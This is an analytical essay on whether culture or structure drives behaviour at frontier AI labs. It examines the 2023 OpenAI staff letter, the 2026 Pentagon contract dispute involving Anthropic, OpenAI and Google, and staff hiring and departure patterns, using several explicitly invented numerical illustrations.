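
The model fits the staff letter because each signature made it easier for the next person to sign. In the following example, with invented numbers, 100 employees are deciding whether to demand their chief executive's return.

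| Private view | People | Will sign once this many have signed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants him back | 10 | 0 |
| Mildly wants him back | 25 | 10 |
| Doesn't mind either way | 40 | 30 |
| Prefers the board, but would sign to avoid being left in an empty company | 22 | 70 |
| Prefers the board and refuses to sign | 3 | Never |

The number of signatures rises from 10 to 35, then 75, and finally 97. Only 35 people wanted the chief executive back, and 22 of the signers would have preferred the board to win. If the 25 mild supporters had each waited for 11 signatures instead of 10, the list would have stopped at 10 names, even with everyone's opinion of him unchanged.

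Near-unanimity is therefore compatible with weak private support but doesn't prove it, since a company in which 97 people passionately wanted their boss back would produce the same total. The extreme sensitivity in Granovetter's example depends on evenly spaced thresholds. If 60 people are willing to sign at once, one person's hesitation matters little. Employees also watch their manager and friends more closely than the running total, so the executives' early signatures may have had more influence than those of junior staff. An anonymous survey during the crisis would have measured belief far better than the letter did.

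The closest source on what signers later said is a Business Insider report from December 2023, based on interviews with current and former employees. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." Another person conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the money at stake. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, adds that staff considered Microsoft slow and that some had felt pressure to sign. A few anonymous people can't represent all 747 signers, but their accounts show that some had reservations about Altman. The threat to join Microsoft was also easier to sign for anyone who didn't expect to carry it out.

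Refusing to sign didn't necessarily mean supporting the board, either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, thought the directors should resign but did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, reports that he objected to details of the letter, in particular that it did not require the new board to be independent, and that he too mentioned pressure to sign. (The letter did ask for two new independent directors, but not for a wholly independent board.)

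### What witnesses said at the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk owned a rival lab, xAI, and wanted Altman removed. His lawyers had good reason to call witnesses who distrusted Altman, so these witnesses are probably not typical of the people who wanted him back. The fact that they still wanted him back is more telling, because it did little to help Musk's case.

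| Witness | How the jury heard the testimony | What the witness stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie Campbell, former safety researcher | Musk's lawyers called her | No stake that the trial coverage mentions, but a chance to explain a signature that sits awkwardly with her criticism of OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist | Musk's lawyers questioned him and asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which the judge refused | About $7 billion in OpenAI shares, and a competing lab of his own |
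| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | The court played a recording during the week Musk's lawyers presented their witnesses | A competing AI company of her own |

Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and came to believe that it was abandoning its commitment to safety. She had nonetheless signed the letter. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article from May 2026, she told the jury she signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. She also said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

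Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and voted to fire him, but changed sides after Microsoft offered everyone jobs and most of the staff threatened to quit. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified (Hemmadi, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026). The Observer reports that he called supporting Altman's return a "Hail Mary." WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he still defends the reasons for the firing but criticizes the other directors for rushing it.

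Sutskever's wealth is an obvious alternative explanation, because a collapse would have wiped out a fortune. In a 2025 deposition he said he had not been concerned about his equity that weekend, but this is weak evidence because anyone might say the same. His explanation does match what he wrote when he signed the letter in 2023, when he publicly regretted his part in the firing and promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company." Campbell described her motives two and a half years later, and she may have remembered them as more consistent than they were.

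Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, was perhaps the most divided of the three. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things, undermined her and was creating chaos, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Yet she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart."

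The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of Altman was right.

All three witnesses had serious doubts about Altman or the company he ran, so their reasons don't fit the idea that staff signed because they believed in their leader. If Campbell was telling the truth, they also don't fit the idea that people signed only to protect their money. By her own account, she wanted Altman back for the sake of safety, and someone who cared only about her units would not have minded which company took safety more seriously.

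Suppose a safety researcher would most like OpenAI to survive under a more careful chief executive. Her second choice is for it to survive under Altman, and her last is for Microsoft to absorb its staff. Once she thinks her first choice is impossible, she signs the letter. Her beliefs determine how she ranks the outcomes, while Microsoft's offer and her colleagues' threats to leave determine which of them she can still get. Even with the same beliefs, she might have stayed and given the board a chance if Microsoft had made no offer. Culture and structure both contributed to her signature, and it would make little sense to give each a percentage.

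The staff would also have largely caused the collapse they feared. Sutskever said in his deposition that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted her remark in their letter, so the executives must have made their prediction before the letter went out. Each new signature then made the prediction more likely to come true. Fortune (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, had promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. Waiting for the findings would have been reasonable if most employees had waited, but it made little sense for anyone who expected colleagues to leave.

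### The safety teams and the departures of 2024

Whether signers stayed or left after the crisis partly tests these explanations. If safety-minded signers had trusted Altman with the mission, most would probably have stayed, but if they had backed him only to prevent a collapse, some would probably have left once the company was stable.

Several signers left OpenAI in 2024, including Murati, Sutskever and Jan Leike. Sutskever and Leike, who had led the superalignment team together, resigned in the same week in May. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and OpenAI disbanded it shortly after they left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. During the crisis he had publicly called on the board that fired Altman to resign, so his criticism did not come from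 a supporter of the firing.

Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of very capable AI and how society could prepare for them. OpenAI dissolved it late in 2024. Members could apply for other jobs in the company, but Campbell said about half left. She saw no position that would let her continue the work she cared about. She had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones they replaced. If she was right, the letter she signed to protect OpenAI's safety work may have helped remove some of the directors most likely to defend it. OpenAI might have closed both teams under the old board too, but it would probably have had to justify that to directors who cared a good deal about safety.

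Leike's complaint was about both culture and structure. He used the word "culture," but his team's shortage of computing power depended on who controlled the budget. His team had apparently kept its beliefs, since its two leaders were still arguing for them when they left, but they had lost the argument over resources. Google's researchers similarly kept their belief in open publication after losing the power to publish freely.

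The departures are weaker evidence of what people thought when they signed. Someone could have trusted Altman in November 2023 and lost that trust in the following months, when OpenAI closed their team. By then, employees had also been able to sell units in the delayed share sale, which made leaving easier. The people who left with public statements are much easier to find than the hundreds who stayed. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left in May 2024, wrote that many people at OpenAI were still working on policy and ethics, and Fortune (2024) noted that dozens more still worked on safety.

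Mowshowitz considers what it would mean if a large share of non-signers were gone six months later. At best, he argues, those who disagreed with the company's direction felt unwelcome or thought their work was doing harm. He also says OpenAI may have frozen them out, which would make other employees' fear of not signing look justified. But so few people declined to sign that a handful of ordinary job changes could produce the same pattern. A fairer comparison would follow signers and non-signers from the same teams over the same period.

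### The case that staff meant what they signed

Most signers may simply have liked working for Altman and thought the board had behaved outrageously. They had good grounds for anger, because the directors had fired the head of a very successful company without giving notice or examples of what he had done. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication," not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Toner's examples and Sutskever's memo became public only later. Given what employees knew that weekend, even someone with no shares could have concluded that the board was incompetent. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still saying in 2026 that he had never got a clear explanation, and he called the firing "amateur city," according to WIRED.

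The best evidence of sincere loyalty comes from people who acted before the letter existed. Maginative reported that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit in solidarity on Friday. They left before hundreds of colleagues had acted and before Microsoft announced its offer on Sunday, so their resignations are stronger evidence of loyalty than the last hundred signatures on Monday. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds were close to zero. Quitting was less risky for them than for most employees because they were well known enough to find work anywhere, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to leave.

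Staff may have been loyal to one another more than to Altman. Murati and several colleagues posted the same sentence on social media, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which doesn't mention him. If employees felt they belonged together and should leave together, that would be a shared norm in the full sense, and so a real effect of culture. Such a norm could have spread quickly even among people who had joined within the past year. But the slogan also suited anyone who wanted to protect the share sale, and posting it required no sacrifice.

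Sutskever's deposition gives some reason to doubt that devotion to Altman was widespread. He had worked beside the staff for almost eight years, and he said he had not expected them to feel strongly about the firing either way. He may have misjudged his colleagues, or they may have been less attached to Altman than the letter suggested until the company itself seemed to be in danger.

Anger at the directors is easier to establish than trust in Altman. It doesn't depend on what he was like in private, and people as different as Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign, and Murati, who distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay, felt it. But the letter demanded both the directors' resignation and Altman's return, so employees who signed it to get rid of the directors were also asking for him to come back.

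## One Pentagon demand put to several labs in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*. Anthropic would not give up two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon barred its products. Over the next two months, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Google accepted the clause.

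The Pentagon's demand comes closer to a natural experiment than the other three episodes. In 2026 the Pentagon, an outside customer, made much the same demand of several competing labs within a few months, for its own reasons. By contrast, Amodei and his colleagues decided when to leave OpenAI, Google when to merge its labs, and OpenAI's directors when to fire Altman. The labs that received the demand sold similar products and recruited from the same pool of researchers. If they answered differently, the cause should lie either in the labs themselves or in how the Pentagon treated each of them.

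### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

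Anthropic was willing to help the military fight. Its rules for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military used Claude, inside a system made by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets in Iran.

On February 26, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) He considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved, though he thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical for national defense. He opposed mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web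 browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two bans would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over the military. The two sides also seem to have meant different things by surveillance, since an "any lawful use" clause would allow the bulk data purchases that worried Amodei.

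### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Google signed in late April. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes parts of Google's contract from a report by The Information. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also made deals, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

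| | Anthropic's existing terms | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
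| Safety filters | None that Anthropic could use to intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits existed only on paper, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff. It accepted a narrower promise than the one Anthropic held out for, but had better means of checking it.

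OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the law and on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The company says its contract locks in today's rules, but the wording it has published gives a date only for a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Its limit on surveillance is stronger. On March 2 OpenAI added language covering purchased personal data, the example Amodei had given, and said the Pentagon had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

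Google seems to have kept the least control over military use. Its contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who thought OpenAI had obtained some contractual guarantee against domestic surveillance and Google had not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses could undo the guarantee.

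In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. Some of its old caution had apparently survived, although a single competition is much easier to give up than a place on the military's classified networks.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

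Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk. Amodei had pointed out that the government had never applied that label to an American company. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

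Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The judge set aside the designation under one law and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law defines a supply chain risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, requires no bad intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

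The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials. As of November 20, Morse expected the court to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

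If the appeals court is right, any lab that refused the clause risked the same designation, but if the California judge is right, a lab that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. In that case, OpenAI and Google could have refused with less serious consequences than Anthropic's experience suggests.

### How similar the labs' choices were

The labs faced different terms. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits it already had, while OpenAI and Google were negotiating new access to classified networks. OpenAI and Google also knew what had happened to Anthropic before they signed, so a lab that shared Anthropic's beliefs might have refused in January but signed in April. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

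It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ever offered Anthropic the terms OpenAI got. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer them to every lab and doesn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that part of the reason was political: the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He was angry at the time and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater," but Trump had just described Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company." If officials offered better terms to companies they liked, the outcomes partly reflect the Pentagon's preferences.

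Michael's email makes the contrast between the labs look even weaker. If he and Amodei had settled on March 4, Anthropic might now have a contract much like OpenAI's, and nobody would treat the episode as proof of an unusual culture, even though Anthropic's leaders would have held the same beliefs.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's refusal

One possibility is that Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a percent of the $19 billion in annualized revenue that Goldman reported in early March. The threatened punishment was much larger. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, although it had reason to estimate high because it was suing over those losses. But its annualized revenue had just risen by 36 percent, or about $5 billion, in two weeks, so even a loss that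 large might have set it back only briefly.

But Anthropic's customers made refusing riskier. It sells mainly to businesses, many of which also work for the government, and more than 100 of them contacted it in alarm. Amazon and Google, which supply its chips, are also military contractors. If Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had taken full effect, the company could have lost its computing power. Amodei may have expected a court to block such a broad ban, but he could not have been sure. A company trying only to maximize that year's revenue would probably have signed.

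Anthropic might have refused to sign to protect its reputation, since signing would have damaged its brand as the "healthy alternative" to OpenAI. After OpenAI signed, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologized for a deal that he said looked "sloppy and opportunistic." But Amodei was defending the two limits in private emails from December, before the dispute reached the press, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He would have had less reason to do that if he were mainly interested in publicity. The emails weaken the brand explanation but don't rule it out, because he could have expected them to come out eventually.

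Amodei had also publicly called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay, so backing down would have been embarrassing. Yet in late February Anthropic dropped another public commitment, its promise to pause development. Pausing could have lost it its place at the frontier, whereas the two bans affected a small part of its business. The events of February 2026 are therefore consistent with two explanations: Anthropic may keep the promises its leaders care most about, or the ones that are least damaging to keep.

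The founders' control probably made it easier to refuse. Anthropic had not yet gone public, so its chief executive did not have to explain a sudden loss of government business to stock-market investors. But control doesn't explain why the founders chose to refuse. Google and OpenAI both signed, even though Google's founders have long held a majority of the votes at its parent company and OpenAI's directors have a duty to consider only the mission on safety matters.

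Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who held Amodei's stated beliefs would refuse 70 percent of the time, and leaders who cared only about money and reputation would refuse 30 percent of the time. The refusal would then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the leaders held those beliefs from 50 to 70 percent. The refusal is also the best counterexample so far to the argument that a lab's safety rules last only until they cost real money, since Anthropic kept the limits and still had a record public offering that November. But the court record covers only what Amodei and a few executives decided, not whether they acted on norms that Anthropic's staff shared or whether the staff would have objected if he had signed.

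### Support for the limits at OpenAI and Google

Many people at the labs that signed agreed with Anthropic. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting its position on February 27. Two weeks later, a group from the two companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Belief in these limits was evidently not unique to Anthropic, so by Crémer's definition it might not be part of Anthropic's culture.

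Employee objections may have had some effect at OpenAI. Employees complained, at least one senior person resigned, and the company strengthened its surveillance clause three days after signing. But customers were protesting at the same time, so we can't tell which group OpenAI was responding to.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced the change, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The change came 11 months before Hegseth's order, so the order cannot have caused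 it. OpenAI had also removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. Anthropic was the only one of the three labs that still had a firm limit when the Pentagon made its demand.

On April 27, 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. News of Google's contract with the Pentagon broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number of signers passed 580, and one Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune in early May that about a thousand people had signed. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

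Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and had asked Jeff Dean for help. He called the deal's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and resigned in June, citing the contract. His resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature, because signing did not require anyone to give up their job.

Google's staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Google could also point out that its competitors had signed. After Anthropic's experience, Google could argue that refusing put the whole company at risk, since it sells the government far more than AI models.

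The letter is weak evidence that Google's culture opposed the contract and its structure prevailed. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so even a thousand signers were less than 1 percent of them. The rest may have approved, not cared, been afraid to sign or never heard about the deal, which Google did not clearly announce internally. The share of DeepMind researchers who signed would be more informative, since some of them thought the contract betrayed the lab's values. If most of them objected, a widely shared belief had no visible effect on the contract, but if few did, the letter shows only that a minority kept the old norm.

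Some of DeepMind's London staff concluded that they needed formal power as well as shared beliefs. In May they began campaigning for union recognition, the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI lab, as Nolan reported. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed over which employees the union would represent. Even if the union wins recognition, it will bargain for staff in London, and the executive who now runs the lab works in California.

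## How hiring and departures sort staff between labs

Labs choose whom to hire, and researchers choose where to apply and when to leave. This sorting complicates every case so far. Anthropic's founders had much in common before the company existed, researchers chose whether to join Google Brain or DeepMind, and many signers of the OpenAI staff letter had joined too recently to have learned much from their colleagues.

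### Separating a lab's effect from its people

Suppose researchers at lab A object to risky releases more often than researchers at lab B. The difference has two parts:

A(a) − B(b) = [A(a) − B(a)] + [B(a) − B(b)]

The capital letter is the lab where people work, and the small letter is the lab that hired them. A(a) is the share of A's recruits who object while working at A, and B(b) is the share of B's recruits who object while working at B. B(a) is the share of A's recruits who would object if they worked at B. The first bracket therefore measures the lab's effect on a given group of people. The second measures selection, because it compares the two groups in the same lab.

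The following numbers are invented.

| Share who object | Working at A | Working at B |
|---|---|---|
| People A hired | 60% | 50% |
| People B hired | 35% | 30% |

An outsider sees only the two rates, 60 and 30, and can't tell that 10 points of the gap come from the lab and 20 from selection. Lab A would raise the rate among B's recruits by only 5 points, perhaps because A's own recruits arrive more willing to listen.

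Nobody can observe the 50 percent directly. People who move from lab A to lab B offer a hint, but they may be the ones who never fitted in at A. The lab's effect also includes its pay and rules as well as its norms, so even a perfect measure of that effect would not show how much of it was culture.

### Who is moving where

The best public figures on these moves come from Zeki Data, a British company whose analysis Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff, and it may have missed people who share little about their jobs online.

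| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 (spring 2023), about 2 (summer 2026) | 27% |

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy to stay, since a lab can raise it just by hiring faster. DeepMind's ratio could have fallen from 12 to 2 without a single extra resignation if it had cut its hiring by five-sixths. Combining the ratio with the growth rate gives a rough idea of how many people leave:

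departures as a share of starting staff = growth ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

This gives about 7 percent a year for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21 percent for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). Both results are approximate, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025. But faster hiring probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's advantage.

New employees also rarely quit in their first few months, and Anthropic has a lot of new employees. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) avoided this problem by following people for the same length of time. In the chapter *#2 AI Labs*, it reported that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The comparison only included people who had joined by about May 2023, and Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start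 of that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. If 150 of its hires qualified, its lead over DeepMind amounted to three people, while its lead over OpenAI amounted to about 20 and is harder to dismiss.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. If these are ratios of the number of moves, size explains some of the gap, because a larger lab has more people who can leave. A fast-growing lab also has more openings. Fortune (2025) mentions that labs were using strict noncompetes, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period. California generally doesn't enforce them, but Britain sometimes does, so some of DeepMind's London researchers may have stayed because they had to.

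Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic advertises its mission and Meta was best known that year for its pay, yet they attracted nearly equal shares. Either the leavers wanted different things, or most of them had reasons that had little to do with either company's reputation.

Departures can also change a lab's apparent beliefs. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind, told Smith in 2023 that people with an academic outlook felt "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority." In an invented example, 60 of a lab's 100 researchers prefer open-ended science and 40 prefer products. If 30 of the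 first group and 5 of the second leave, the share who prefer science falls from 60 to 46 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Zeki links DeepMind's staff losses to its tighter publication rules, which would have driven out the people who cared most about publishing.

### How quickly newcomers outnumber everyone else

A lab that grows by 152 percent in a year ends up with 2.52 times as many people. Even if nobody leaves, only about 40 percent (1 ÷ 2.52) of the staff at the end of the year were there at the start. The next table shows the same calculation for longer periods.

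| Most of today's research staff who could have been there | 1 year ago | 2 years ago | 3 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 79% | 62% | 49% |

These are upper limits, and growth in any single year may have been faster or slower than the average. Counts of Anthropic's whole workforce look similar. The company had 2,500 employees in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez) and about 5,300 on September 30, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At least 53 percent of the September staff had therefore been there less than eight months.

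If Anthropic's staff keep behaving as they did before its rapid hiring, either longer-serving employees are passing on their norms or the company keeps hiring the same sort of person. Any test of whether behavior has stayed the same must look at conduct that newcomers control. Amodei and a few other executives refused the Pentagon's demand, and the founders still run the company, so the refusal doesn't show how newcomers behave. A better measure would be how often engineers in their first year report a problem that delays a release.

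Anthropic tries to pass on its norms through Amodei's talks to the whole staff every two weeks. It also selects for culture when hiring. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that every candidate has a culture interview, conducted by an employee nominated for the job. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A source told Axios that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which suggests that he doesn't fully trust the interviews to select the right people.

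He has reason to doubt it, because candidates can guess the answer the company wants. Some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through Anthropic's hiring process, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy about losing everything. That answer may be better evidence of honesty than a rehearsed yes. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its pay offers, according to The State of AI. This probably doesn't put off many of the people who care most about pay, since base salaries for some senior engineers are $320,000 to $405,000, plus stock.

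Surveying the same people when they join and a year later would help separate selection from the passing on of norms. The question could be whether they would accept a large personal loss to prevent a dangerous release. With invented numbers, three patterns would each leave a workforce in which 60 percent say yes:

| Yes in the first week | Yes a year later | What happened in between | Likely explanation |
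|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Few people changed their answer | Selection in hiring |
| 30% | 60% | Many of the same people changed their answer | Norms passed on by colleagues |
| 30% | 60% | Half the group left, all of whom had said no | Selection through departures |

The third pattern is unlikely at Anthropic if only about 7 percent of its researchers leave each year, but departures could matter more at DeepMind. The survey would have to be anonymous and run by outsiders, because new hires may be reluctant to tell their employer that they joined for the stock. It would also need to include staff at other labs, to show whether views were changing across the industry.

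Anthropic may already have the data for another test. Two former employees told Axios that the question about money is new, although Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held some kind of culture interview since it began. If people hired just after Anthropic added the question behave differently from those hired just before, and colleagues have had equal time to influence both groups, selection would be a good explanation. The rising value of the stock would weaken the comparison somewhat, because it probably attracted different applicants at about the same time.

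### What Meta's offers tested

In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire top researchers from rival companies for a new superintelligence group. Altman said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. Even so, the offers roughly tested how much money it took to get someone to leave.

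OpenAI lost the most people. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a machine-compiled list of 51 moves that the press reported between January 2025 and August 2026, includes 14 people who went from OpenAI to Meta, more than on any other route. Among them were Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its new group, and Jiahui Yu, who had led work on perception. Amodei said in July 2025 that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Zuckerberg. He refused to match individual offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. Meta did hire at least one Anthropic engineer, Joel Pobar, who had worked at Meta before.

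However, the test doesn't account for how many offers Meta made. Fourteen acceptances would suggest weak loyalty if Meta had made 20 offers to OpenAI's staff and strong loyalty if it had made 200. Nor has anyone shown that Meta offered people at Anthropic as much. Meta presumably has a list of every offer, its size and whether the person accepted, which would allow a real comparison between the labs.

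A refusal is also hard to interpret when the person holds stock that is rising quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an Anthropic researcher held $10 million in stock in mid-2025, half of it vested, and Meta offered her $100 million more than her current pay. By leaving, she would have kept the vested half and given up only the other $5 million.

break-even rise = extra pay offered ÷ present value of the unvested stock

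On money alone, she should have refused only if she expected the stock to rise more than twentyfold (100 ÷ 5), or by even more if she disliked risk. If she had forgotten that she could keep her vested shares, she would have calculated a threshold of tenfold.

Anthropic's stock had risen a great deal by the time of its public offering. Cameron reports that before the offering, employees held 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and that this price averaged $2.91. Companies normally set it at the stock's estimated value when they grant the option. The offering price was $83, more than 28 times as high. Employees received their options on many dates, so these figures don't show how much the stock rose after mid-2025, but some people who turned Meta down may have ended up richer for it.

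They couldn't have known that in 2025, and expecting a twentyfold rise took unusual confidence. But people who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely than most to have that confidence, and are also the most likely to believe in a lab's mission. Even a researcher who planned to give all her shares away would have had a reason to stay, since a higher price meant more to give.

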